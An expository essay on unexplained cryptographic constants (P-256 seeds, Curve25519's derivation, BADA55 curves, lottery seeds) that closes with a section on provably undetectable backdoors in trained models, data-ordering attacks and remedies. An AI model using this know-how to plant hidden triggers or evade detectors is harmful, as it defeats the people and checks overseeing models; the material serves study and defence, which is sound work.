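The standards bodies kept no useful record of the seeds. In 2005 the Brainpool group, which was designing its own curves, complained that the seeds had not been explained. In 2019 Steve Weis asked NIST for its documents on the seeds under the Freedom of Information Act, and NIST replied that it had none. The exchange is in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

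Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied the curves, told Bernstein by email in 2014 and 2015 that the NSA had made every seed by hashing a humorous message. Nobody could remember the exact wording, he wrote, but it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter that changed for each attempt. His colleague Bob Reiter, who had written the code, had also forgotten the details. "We really didn't think it would ever matter", Solinas added. Bernstein and Lange hashed many such sentences without finding a match.

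Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year Valsorda and a group of contributors offered $12,288 for the phrases behind five of the seeds, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. Half was for the first phrase and half for the complete set. Valsorda did not believe the NSA had rigged the curves, and hoped the search would settle the matter. He warned entrants that the second-hand memories of a sentence might be wrong.

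They were wrong. The seeds came from the generator drand48, which was fed clock times that Anthropic identified in 2026. Valsorda has declared the bounty claimed.

Bernstein and Lange had argued that even finding the sentence would be no evidence of innocence. Varying names, punctuation and number formats gives more than a billion plausible messages, so a cheat could have tried them all and kept one that led to a weak curve. The same objection applies to clock times, but there are fewer of them. If the program counted whole seconds and took one seed from each starting time, the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year would give about 120,000 curves with a prime number of points. A cheat limited to that year would have needed a secret attack that worked on about one such curve in 120,000 to have a good chance of success.

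Even if a cheat had been willing to start the generator from any value, the same program could have produced at most 2⁴⁸ seeds, because drand48 has only 48 bits of internal state. About 2⁴⁰ of those seeds would give a curve with a prime number of points, whereas the isogeny method needs 2⁶¹. The cheat would therefore have had to generate about 2⁸² weak curves to expect a match, which was far out of reach in 1997. The clock times are better evidence for P-256 than a forgotten joke would have been, because they would have left a cheat far fewer seeds to search.

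### The DES S-boxes

Unexplained constants can also make a system stronger. DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, contains eight tables called S-boxes, each replacing six bits with four. IBM designed the cipher with the NSA's involvement, and neither explained how the designers had chosen the 512 entries. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how a small difference between two inputs spreads through a cipher. DES resisted the attack unusually well, and replacing its S-boxes with random tables made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, disclosed that the team had known of the attack in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons secret because publishing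 them would have revealed the attack.

Koblitz and Menezes describe a similar case. The NSA proposed the hash function SHA in 1993 and made a small change to it two years later without saying why. About a decade afterwards, researchers found fast attacks on the original version that did not work on the changed one.

These cases show that the NSA's silence about a constant is weak evidence of sabotage. They also weaken the argument that outsiders would have found any attack the NSA knew about. The designers of DES and the NSA knew of an important attack method some fifteen years before academics published it, and someone with that lead could have used it to choose weak tables instead of strong ones. Long gaps are still possible, because the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 had escaped public notice for decades. Valsorda infers that they affect both P-256 and Curve25519.

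### How Bernstein chose Curve25519

Daniel Bernstein chose Curve25519 by writing down his requirements for a curve and taking the smallest number that met them, without using a seed. Bernstein (2016), in *The first 10 years of Curve25519*, dates the first talk about the curve to May 2005, a year before NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG. His aim was speed, and his software was more than twice as fast as earlier programs at the same estimated security level.

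Bernstein (2006), in *Curve25519*, begins with the prime. He wanted it as close as possible to a power of 2. For p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, the number 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19, so a program can cut a long product at the 255th bit, multiply the upper part by 19 and add it to the lower part. This is much faster than ordinary division. He also wanted the prime to fit just inside a whole number of 32-bit computer words, and he considered eight words enough for comfortable security. He compared these candidates:

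- 2²⁵⁵ + 95, 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and 2²⁵⁵ − 31
- 2²⁵⁴ + 79
- 2²⁵³ + 51 and 2²⁵³ + 39

He took 2²⁵⁵ − 19 because 19 is the smallest of the six differences.

Bernstein chose an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax² + x, which the mathematician Peter Montgomery had studied in 1987. On such a curve, a program can compute multiples of a point quickly from the x-coordinate alone. Only A was left to choose. Each step of the computation includes a multiplication by (A − 2)/4, so Bernstein wanted that factor to be a small whole number.

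Bernstein's main condition on A was that the number of points on the curve, and the number on a companion curve called the twist, should have almost no small factors. For about half of the possible values of x, the right-hand side of the equation is a square modulo p, and x belongs to a point on the curve. The other values belong to points on the twist. Software that uses only x does the same calculation for both, so an attacker could send a public key from the twist. If the number of points there had small factors, the replies could reveal the remainder of the victim's secret key after division by each of them. Checking every incoming key would also prevent this, but it takes time.

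Some small factors are unavoidable. The number of points on any curve of this form is a multiple of 4, and so is the number on its twist. The two numbers add up to 2p + 2, which for this prime leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. If both were odd multiples of 4, their sum would be a multiple of 8, so one of them must be a multiple of 8. The best possible result is therefore 4 times a prime on one curve and 8 times a prime on the other, and Bernstein rejected every A that gave anything else. The remaining factors are harmless because every secret key in his system is a multiple of 8, so dividing it by 2, 4 or 8 always leaves a remainder of zero.

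The three smallest positive values of A that pass are 358990, 464586 and 486662. Bernstein rejected the first two because each gives a prime slightly smaller than 2²⁵². A secret key is 8 times a number between 2²⁵¹ and 2²⁵² − 1, so a user could pick a key that is 8 times that prime. Multiplying a point by that key could give the zero point, whatever the point was. The chance of picking such a key is about one in 2²⁵¹, far too small to matter, but people writing standards and software would still have to decide how to handle it. Bernstein wrote that discussing the question was harder than switching to another A. With 486662, both primes are above 2²⁵², so no valid key is 8 times either of them.

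This is the least compelling step in the derivation, because it avoids a problem that will never occur. But a reader who rejects that reason can suspect only that the designer chose among three values, which gives less than two bits of freedom.

### Repeating the check

A reader with free mathematical software such as Sage can check the derivation without trusting Bernstein:

1. Test the six candidates for primality, and look for any prime closer to a power of 2 in the same range of sizes.
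2. Go through A = 6, 10, 14 and so on, the values for which (A − 2)/4 is a positive whole number. Skip any A for which A² − 4 is a square modulo p, because the paper's definition excludes it.
3. For each remaining A, let the software count the points on the curve, and subtract the result from 2p + 2 to get the number on the twist.
4. Keep A if one number is 4 times a prime and the other is 8 times a prime. The first three survivors should be 358990, 464586 and 486662.
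5. Compare their primes with 2²⁵².

Counting the points for all 121,665 values of A up to and including 486662 would have taken a single PC about ten weeks at the speed of the 1998 program that Bernstein and Lange cite.

Checking only the final curve is much quicker. Bernstein gives the number of points as 8p₁ for the curve and 4p₂ for the twist, where

p₁ = 2²⁵² + 27742317777372353535851937790883648493

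p₂ = 2²⁵³ − 55484635554744707071703875581767296995

Eight times the long number in the first line is 36 less than four times the long number in the second, so the two counts add up to 2²⁵⁶ − 36, which equals 2p + 2.

This sum alone does not show that the individual counts are right, but Bernstein and Lange describe a short proof. The first step is to check that p₁ is prime and that p₁ times the curve's standard starting point, whose x-coordinate is 9, is the zero point. The number of points on the curve must then be a multiple of p₁. Hasse's theorem puts that number within 2√p of p + 1. This range is much narrower than p₁, and the only multiple of p₁ inside it is 8p₁, so the curve has 8p₁ points.

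### SafeCurves' grades of rigidity

Bernstein and Lange launched the SafeCurves site in 2013 to compare curves in use and proposed ones. One of its criteria is rigidity, and SafeCurves has four grades of it:

| Grade | How the designer reached the curve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rigid | The designer has explained the whole process | Curve25519 |
| Somewhat rigid | Some steps lack an explanation, but they give the designer few bits of control | secp256k1, the curve used in Bitcoin |
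| Manipulatable | A large input, such as a seed, lacks an explanation, so the designer could have tried many | P-256 |
| Trivially manipulatable | A large input lacks an explanation, and the designer could have worked backwards to it from a chosen curve | FRP256v1, from the French security agency ANSSI |

Curves in the first two grades pass. The last two grades differ because SHA-1 limits how P-256 could have been chosen. ANSSI published its coefficients without any explanation, so it could have picked a weak curve even if only one existed. The NSA could have obtained a weak curve only by trying seeds and hashing each with SHA-1, so the weakness would have had to be common enough for that search to find.

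The grade for P-256 dates from when its seed was completely unexplained. Now that the seed is known to come from a clock time, the unexplained part is much smaller than 160 bits, and P-256 is closer to the "somewhat rigid" grade. But even a single year of possible starting times gives about 25 bits of freedom, compared with fewer than two for Bernstein's choice among the three values of A.

Curve25519 passes all eleven SafeCurves criteria, one of which is rigidity. P-256 fails rigidity and three others, which mostly concern how easily a programmer can write simple software for the curve that is also fast and secure. Those three failures are unrelated to the seed, and programmers can work around some of them. Valsorda notes that the NIST curves now have addition formulas that work for every pair of points, which removes the most dangerous source of programming errors. Bernstein is judging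 his own curve on SafeCurves, so the site's explanations and repeatable checks deserve more weight than its verdict.

Curve25519's small coefficient gives up the protection that the X9 committee had hoped random curves would provide against an unknown attack on curves with a special form. Bernstein checked that his curve lacks the structures behind the known attacks, but nobody can check a curve against unknown attacks. He and Lange reply that random choices are not always safer. The number of points on a typical random curve has no large prime factor, which makes the curve much weaker than the ones people use. They see no basis for guessing whether an undiscovered attack is more likely to affect Curve25519 or a random curve that meets the same conditions.

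Valsorda accepts that tracing the seeds makes the NIST curves more rigid, but he thinks people overrate rigidity in general. In his view, no choice is objectively best, and a designer can find rational arguments for many different ones.

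## What an openly justified constant can still hide

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, had already tried to count the arguments a designer can find for different curves. They wrote it as mock advice to a corrupt standards official who knows a secret attack on a small share of the curves that everyone else considers safe. The official wants to standardise one of these weak curves and needs a derivation that the public will accept.

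The team had no secret attack, so as a harmless stand-in for a weakness they looked for curves with the string BADA55 in a coefficient written in hexadecimal (digits 0 to 9 and A to F). If an innocent-looking derivation can produce such a curve, another can produce one with an equally rare secret weakness, as long as the official can recognise a weak curve by computation.

The official's task is easiest when the public asks for no justification, as with the French curve FRP256V1. A single processor core took 78 minutes to find a curve that passed all the public safety tests and had the string repeated throughout its coefficient. When the public asks for a hashed seed, the official has to search through seeds. With a hash function newer than SHA-1, 41 graphics cards took seven hours to find a curve over P-256's prime whose coefficient begins with BADA55EC, which is true of only about one coefficient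 in four billion.

### A million ways to use a natural constant

In 2005 the Brainpool group tried to rule out such a search by taking its seeds from natural constants. Its procedure extracts bits from e = 2.718…, hashes them to get the coefficients a and b, and tests the resulting curve. If the curve fails, the procedure adds one to the seed and repeats until a curve passes. The primes come from pi in a similar way. Someone still had to choose these rules, although a designer who follows them can't choose the seed.

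Bernstein and colleagues wrote a rival procedure for a 224-bit curve that looks at least as respectable. It starts from cos(1) instead of e, replaces the ageing SHA-1 with SHA3-512, and simply counts upwards. It flips every bit of the seed for a to get the seed for b. The first safe curve it reaches has the string BADA55 in its coefficient a. Because a has 128 hexadecimal digits, the string would appear there by chance in about one curve in 136,000.

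The team had found this procedure by varying every detail that a designer could defend:

| Detail of the procedure | Options tried |
|---|---|
| Natural constant, such as pi, e, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | almost 34 |
| Where to start reading its bits, and whether to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Order of the bytes | 2 |
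| How to get the seeds for a and b from each other | 8 |

Multiplying these numbers gives close to a million procedures. The team tried about 2²⁰ of them in a few hours on a computing cluster. With a one in 136,000 chance for each, about eight should contain the string. A designer can justify every option, for example by citing the Brainpool standard for SHA-1 or maximum security for SHA3-512. The designer can defend a 32-bit or 64-bit counter as suited to machines with the same word size.

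The team published a second procedure, based on e, that leads to the same string, because a sceptic might suspect that they had generated a handful of curves, noticed an amusing string in one of them and pretended to have wanted it all along. They could have had more than 2³⁰ procedures if they had also varied the prime and the form of the equation, which they kept fixed. In their experience, people who saw one finished procedure could think of only a few ways to change it and found it inconceivable that there were a million.

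The team also discovered that Brainpool's published procedure did not produce most of Brainpool's curves. When they programmed the rules from the 2005 standard, the results differed from the printed curves at every size below 512 bits. The rules also fed the same number to the hash function twice, so in the 224-bit curve they generate, the end of a reappears at the start of b. A later Brainpool document contains slightly different rules that do give the printed curves. The team found no correction or earlier mention of the mismatch. It looks like an honest mistake, but anyone who had run the original procedure would have noticed it, and publishing a derivation offers little assurance until someone checks it.

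### Counting the designer's freedom

Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, give a formula for what this freedom is worth. Suppose a share ε of the acceptable curves has a secret weakness, and the designer can choose among N of them. The probability that at least one of the N is weak is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

which is close to Nε as long as Nε is small. The formula assumes that the N curves are statistically independent.

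Suppose a weakness affects one curve in a million, and a designer has a million acceptable justifications to choose from. Each justification has a 0.999999 probability of leading to a sound curve, so the probability that all of them do is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 0.37. The designer therefore has a 63 per cent chance of finding a weak curve with a respectable derivation. With three million justifications, the chance would be 95 per cent, and with only one, it would be one in a million.

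The table applies the formula to several ways of choosing a curve, again for a weakness that affects one curve in a million.

| What the designer can vary | Number of choices | Chance of finding a weak curve |
|---|---|---|
| Curve25519, only the last choice among three values of A | 3 | 0.0003% |
| The fastest curve that meets some set of security rules | fewer than 960 | under 0.1% |
| P-256, one year of clock times | about 120,000 | 11% |
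| The smallest coefficient that meets some set of rules | 294,912 | 26% |
| A Brainpool-like procedure | about 2²⁰ | 65% |
| The same, with the prime and the equation also open | over 2³⁰ | practically certain |

The figure 294,912 comes from the team's analysis of a 2014 Microsoft proposal. Its designers used no hashing and chose the smallest coefficient that met their criteria, and a later draft described the process as free of "opportunities for manipulation". Bernstein and colleagues replied by listing criteria that a designer could defend: four security levels, eight sizes of prime, eight options for the prime's shape, and 24 combinations of curve form and permitted small factors. Five minor decisions multiply the total by 48.

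Requiring designers to choose the fastest curve removes most of this freedom, because rivals can measure speed and reject anything slower. The team estimated that fewer than 80 primes would be fast enough, with 12 defensible sets of security rules for each. Curve25519 is their main example of a curve chosen this way. They knew of no proposal that left the designer only one curve to choose.

All these counts depend on a judgement about what people will accept. The team based theirs on constants that cryptographers had already accepted without complaint, such as the sines in the hash function MD5 and the square roots in SHA-1, and admitted that a full list would require psychological experiments. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, agreed that a Brainpool-like search leaves 17 to 20 bits of freedom, but thought that curves chosen for efficiency leave only a few bits of arbitrary choice.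 That holds only if everyone agrees on what counts as efficient, and Perrin worried that this agreement might "dissolve in debates about target platforms".

Gil (2015), in *How rigid is rigid enough?*, listed the plausible fast primes between 300 and 521 bits and the proposed ways of choosing a curve for each, and arrived at about 138 reasonable curves. Gil then looked for known properties common enough to turn up in a set that small. One was a secure twist. At these sizes, about one in 50 curves with a prime number of points has one. By the formula, a designer with 138 curves to choose from has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one with a property that common.

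Whether ten bits of freedom are too many therefore depends on how rare the secret weakness is, and that rarity varies widely among the known attacks. The team estimates that about one 256-bit curve in 100 has a twist weak enough to attack in 2⁵⁰ operations. Curves with exactly p points are rarer than one in 2¹⁰⁰. Limiting a designer to fewer than 960 choices protects well against a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million, but hardly at all against one that affects one in a hundred.

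### The 2014 dispute at the IETF

A small N limits what a cheat can do, but even an honestly chosen curve may be vulnerable to an unpublished attack. Cryptographers argued about this in January 2014 on the mailing list of the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises the IETF, the internet's standards body. They compared rigid curves like Curve25519 with pseudorandom ones like Brainpool's. One critic of rigidity was Daniel Brown of Certicom, who had helped to file the patent application that described the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

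*Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom* (Rowan, 2014) quotes Brown's objection and replies to it. People who suspected the NSA of searching for a weak P-256 had to assume that the agency knew a secret attack. Brown pointed out that they had "zero knowledge that Curve25519 resists the hypothetical attack" and asked what rigidity was supposed to resist.

Rowan answered that it resists deliberate selection. Three groups had separately applied SafeCurves' criteria and arrived at the same parameters for a larger curve, E-521, which suggests that the criteria left them little choice. Brown then asked how to minimise the chance of picking a weak curve. Rowan conceded that any such choice is blind. The best available guess was that an unknown attack would resemble the known ones, so a designer should choose a curve well clear of those and explain how. Rowan accepted that nobody knew whether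 this was better than choosing at random.

Choosing a curve at random can also introduce a weakness by chance. Brainpool's 256-bit curve has a weak twist, apparently because its designers had not considered twists relevant, and the pseudorandom procedure did not prevent it.

Brown and Rowan were both right, because they were talking about different terms in the formula. A cheating designer who can choose among N curves raises the probability of a weak one from ε to about Nε. Rigidity brings that probability back towards ε by making N small, but it cannot lower ε. If a secret attack breaks one curve in a million, anyone who suspects the NSA of searching for a weak curve has good reason to prefer Curve25519 to P-256. But if the attack breaks every curve of that size, ε is 1 and the number of choices makes no difference.

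### Constants from a lottery

Another way to limit cheating is to make the designer commit to the procedure before anyone can know the seed. The designer may still have a million defensible procedures to choose from, but cannot tell which will lead to a weak curve.

The company CryptoExperts used this idea for the Million Dollar Curve, which takes its seed from national lotteries. Baignères (2016), in *The importance of rigidity in cryptographic standards*, describes the steps:

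1. The designers publish the security criteria and a program that turns any seed into a curve that meets them.
2. They publish an ordered list of future lottery draws and the rule for turning the results into a seed. A timestamped commitment fixes all of this.
3. The lotteries take place, and their results are public.
4. Anyone can collect the results, recompute the seed and run the program.

The rule numbers the possible results of each lottery. If a draw gives the numbers c₁ < c₂ < … < cₘ, its index is

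C(c₁ − 1, 1) + C(c₂ − 1, 2) + … + C(cₘ − 1, m)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. In a toy lottery that draws two numbers from 1 to 4, the six possible results get the indices 0 to 5, and a draw of 2 and 4 becomes 1 + 3 = 4. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results and so supplies nearly 24 random bits. The rule then combines the indices of many lotteries into one large number. Lotteries around the world supply about 5,000 bits a week, and the curve needed 8,192, so the designers could collect enough in under two weeks.

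Baignères also considered other public sources. Anyone with enough money can manipulate stock prices, forecasters can partly predict the weather a few days ahead, and Bitcoin miners may have some influence over the Bitcoin record. Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed collecting messages that anyone could post on Twitter, adding an image from a webcam over a car park, and putting the result through a deliberately slow hash function. Because the function is slow, a participant can't work out before the collection closes which last message would give a desired seed. People who post a message don't have to rely on strangers for the randomness. But users can delete tweets, which makes later checks harder, and the organiser has to carry out several steps correctly during the process.

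Using lotteries to pick the seed means that people have to trust the lotteries instead of the curve's designers. Baignères lists the lotteries' bad reputation as the method's main drawback. The last draw matters most, because all the others are known by then. Someone who could rig a final draw of six numbers from 49 would in principle have almost 14 million seeds to choose from, which is more freedom than the Brainpool-like procedures gave.

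The designers' commitment also has to be widely known before the draws. Otherwise, someone could quietly timestamp a million different procedures, wait for the results and publicise only the one that led to a weak curve.

The method works for any constant that a program can derive from a seed, and a developer could in principle draw a model's training seed the same way. Elliptic curves generated this way are slower because the prime also comes from the lottery. It is therefore not close to a power of 2, and software cannot use the shortcut that makes Curve25519 fast. Baignères found both the lottery and the Twitter method convincing but acknowledged that others did not, and concluded that no source of public randomness would ever be perfect.

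### The warning of December 2026

Brown's objection gained force on 2 December 2026, when the NSA cited the AI companies' discoveries in urging operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers as well. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI added that they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 rather than in several years.

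On 7 December, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) still described the affected cryptography as unspecified. Valsorda finds further hints of an attack on 256-bit curves in the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. The list includes P-256, EdDSA (a type of signature that usually runs on a form of Curve25519) and pairing-based cryptography, most of which works in groups of about 2²⁵⁶ points. It does not include RSA, an older system that doesn't use elliptic curves. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would need a breakthrough in quantum hardware to be a threat now, and the NSA mentioned none.

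Hurst sees less significance in the list and suspects a simpler reason for the urgency, which is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how long it takes to replace its equipment. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded to the advisory by referring organisations to its existing timetable, which sets a target of the start of 2031 for the most important work.

Valsorda's reading gained some support the next day, when Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. These authorities sign the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so anyone who could forge their signatures could impersonate a site. According to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on such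 an authority, though nearly all of them will expire before the deadline.

The replacements may depend on P-384 or RSA. A large quantum computer would break both as well as P-256, so fear of quantum computers alone is a poor reason for the switch. Google may believe that P-256 is weaker against ordinary computers, which would better explain the switch, or it may just be following the NSA's list. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, reports that Google did not explain why it singled out P-256 and cited only the NSA's call for urgency.

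We can infer less about Curve25519 from the decision. Google still recommends a key agreement method that combines Curve25519 with a post-quantum algorithm, which should stay secure as long as either part does.

The figure of 85 bits of security that Cook passes on comes from a rumour that an N-bit curve now gives N/3 bits instead of N/2. That rule would reduce P-384 from 192 bits to 128, which would explain why the NSA still accepts it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the government asked them to pause the work. This is compatible with an attack that needs much less computing power than people expected but still a great deal.

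Wang (2026) speculates in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the NSA knew of the weakness much earlier. In its 2015 list, the agency required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but accepted 128 from RSA. That same year, it advised vendors who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. The NSA gave quantum computers as its reason, but Wang finds this unconvincing because they also threaten RSA and were a distant prospect in 2015.

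The evidence is thin. The agency also said that older systems would stay in use longer than it had planned, which is an ordinary reason to keep accepting RSA. If Wang is right, however, the NSA had no need to influence anyone's choice of curve, because it only had to keep quiet while the public went on using 256-bit curves, including the one Bernstein had chosen openly and for good reasons.

If Valsorda is right, Curve25519's rigidity gave its users no protection against this weakness, because nobody had planted it. Anyone can still check Bernstein's derivation and see that he had almost no room to cheat. A 256-bit curve from a lottery, such as the Million Dollar Curve, would presumably be just as weak, and only a larger curve would have helped. If the rumoured figures are also right, P-384, whose seed nobody outside the NSA could explain until 2026, is now about 2⁴³ times as hard to break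 as Curve25519.

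## Proofs that a backdoor can be invisible in the weights

No test of the point Q could show whether its designer had kept a secret, because honest and dishonest designers are equally likely to publish any given point. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that trained models can have much the same problem. Until then, researchers had kept proposing new ways to hide backdoors and new ways to find them, without knowing whether detectors would eventually catch them all. The proofs show that, for some kinds of model, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical detector will find unless someone breaks the underlying cryptography.

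### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm that the client has specified. A dishonest trainer uses a different procedure, which produces a model and a backdoor key. A tester receives a model and must decide which of the two procedures produced it. The tester's advantage is the probability of reporting a backdoor when there is one minus the probability of reporting a backdoor when there is none. The advantage is 0 for a tester who decides by tossing a coin and 1 for a tester who is always right.

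A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester has an advantage noticeably above 0. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for efficient testers who can only send inputs and read the answers, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for those who have every weight and the training data.

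An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce a model's accuracy, because a tester could then detect it by measuring accuracy. Such a backdoor also makes robustness impossible to certify from the finished model. Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, every input will have an adversarial example close by, and no efficient test will distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust one.

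### A backdoor for any model

The first theorem shows that a trainer can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor, whatever the training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The backdoored classifier behaves like the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who can query both versions as often as they like will not find an input on which they differ. This guarantee is much stronger than that of a rare trigger, because it holds even if the tester chooses inputs cleverly.

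Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor non-replicable because someone who has collected many inputs, each before and after the change that activates the backdoor, still cannot activate it on a new input. If the bank in their example caught ten customers with doctored loan applications, it would know that something was wrong, but it could not alter an eleventh application to activate the backdoor.

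Someone who reads the weights can find the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it, and the theorem does not guarantee that anything is hidden from such a reader. But the reader could not use it without the secret key.

### Tampering with only the random choices

The second theorem gives white-box undetectability, but for a much narrower class of models, those trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. The method uses a network with one hidden layer, a layer of calculations between the input and the answer. The trainer fills this layer with random numbers, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the layer's results into a yes or a no.

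The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. If so, a trainer can plant a backdoor with any training data, and no efficient tester will detect it, even with all the weights and the data. The key to the backdoor is a fixed small change that reverses the model's answer when added to an input. If the input has d numbers, the key changes only about d^ε of them, where ε can be any number above zero. With ε = 1/3, that is about 100 numbers out of a million.

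The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers in the hidden layer. These contain a faint regular pattern along one secret direction, and an efficient way of recognising it would also solve the lattice problems. The trainer can therefore publish the random numbers along with everything else. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements.

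Dual_EC_DRBG offered the same opportunity, because whoever supplied Q, which should have been random, could keep the secret e in P = eQ. When a client demands proof that the trainer used the right algorithm and data, the check is like a laboratory certifying that a product uses the standard's Q. The product passes, but whoever holds e can still use the backdoor.

Even unlimited computing power would not help someone test whether Q was chosen honestly. The tampered random numbers, however, have a slightly different distribution from honest ones, and this difference is hidden only because the lattice problems are hard to solve. Honest random numbers also almost never contain the hidden pattern, so an outsider who found the key to such a model would have evidence of tampering, whereas finding e would not be evidence that Q was tampered with.

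Using the backdoor also exposes the key. The key is the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then reverse the model's answer on any input. By contrast, an eavesdropper who uses e against Dual_EC_DRBG reveals nothing about e.

An earlier attack had exploited random choices in the training of more ordinary networks. A common training method goes through the data in small batches, in random order. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, planted backdoors by choosing which genuine examples the network received and when, without altering or adding any. On a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked 91 per cent of the time on average if the attacker could read the model during training, and 68 per cent if not. Backdoors planted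 with altered photographs worked 99 per cent of the time. The experiments show that a model trained only on genuine data can still contain a backdoor, but they don't prove that a tester couldn't detect it.

### Three ways to secure the randomness

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies for a client who wants to check that the trainer did the agreed computation:

- The verifier supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
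- The trainer proves that it sampled the numbers properly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

If the verifier supplies the numbers, the verifier rather than the trainer can tamper with them. This is fine when the verifier is a bank that will be the model's only user. If the model had other users, they would have to trust the bank, much as Juniper's customers had to trust Juniper's own Q.

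Joint generation avoids this problem. Suppose three servers generate a random digit together. Each picks a digit and publishes a commitment to it. Then they all reveal their digits, add them up and keep the last digit of the sum. If they picked 7, 2 and 5, the result is 4. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to fix their digits before the honest server revealed its own. The Million Dollar Curve used lotteries for the same purpose.

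A trainer could also derive the numbers by a public rule, as NIST's appendix allowed for Q. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a version for ordinary training, in which the trainer must compute the training seed from the dataset. The seed then fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order. As with the hashed curve seeds, a trainer can't work backwards from a convenient starting point but can try many slightly different datasets. This search would be of little use for planting the 2022 backdoor, because honestly generated numbers practically never contain its hidden pattern.

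Proving that a computation was correct takes considerably more work than doing it, though Goldwasser and colleagues hope the technology will improve. They see a more serious problem: all three remedies assume that the client already knows what computation it wants and is paying only for computing power. Often the client also pays for expertise, and the provider decides how to train the model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work.

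Companies that release the weights of large models are usually in this position. They choose the data, the network's structure and the training code, so a checker has no agreed algorithm to compare theirs with. Securing the random numbers would still leave the companies free to make all these other choices.

### How much the 2022 backdoor is worth

The white-box theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, which few people would choose for a demanding task today. Modern networks also start from random weights, but training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training.

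Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The 2022 paper does not examine what an outsider could do without the key. For the lattice-based backdoor, an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples that are stronger than the ones the key provides. The theorem that nobody can tell the tampered model from an honest one still holds, but the key gives its holder no power that others lack, because the honest model is already at least as easy to fool.

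An experiment from September 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the lattice-based backdoor with ordinary scientific software. One of the team has an NSA email address. Their backdoored model was right on 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs, and a clean one on 68.4 per cent. The key changed the model's answer 87 per cent of the time, and over 99 per cent after an adjustment. A random fake key changed it 49 per cent of the time. The team treats 49 per cent as the chance level, so the real key's higher rate shows that the backdoor responds to its own key. But the fake key's rate also means that an outsider would typically need only about two random attempts to change an answer.

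Collins and colleagues also ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, and none found a significant difference from a clean model. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The team checked the tests by comparing two clean models and again found no difference, which suggests that the tests don't raise false alarms but doesn't show that they would catch a badly hidden backdoor. The models were also small, taking at most 128 numbers as input. The team chose these sizes for convenience and did not check whether they make the lattice problem hard. The team adds that a company that keeps logs might notice the same change in many unrelated inputs.

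### Deep networks

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a theorem for networks with many layers. It applies to every efficient training algorithm whose networks meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers preserve distances to within a limited factor, so they can't turn a small difference into a very large one or a large difference into a very small one.
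- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values 0 to 255 in a picture.

Any such algorithm has a dishonest version that tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The honest and tampered networks are statistically close, so even a tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in telling them apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

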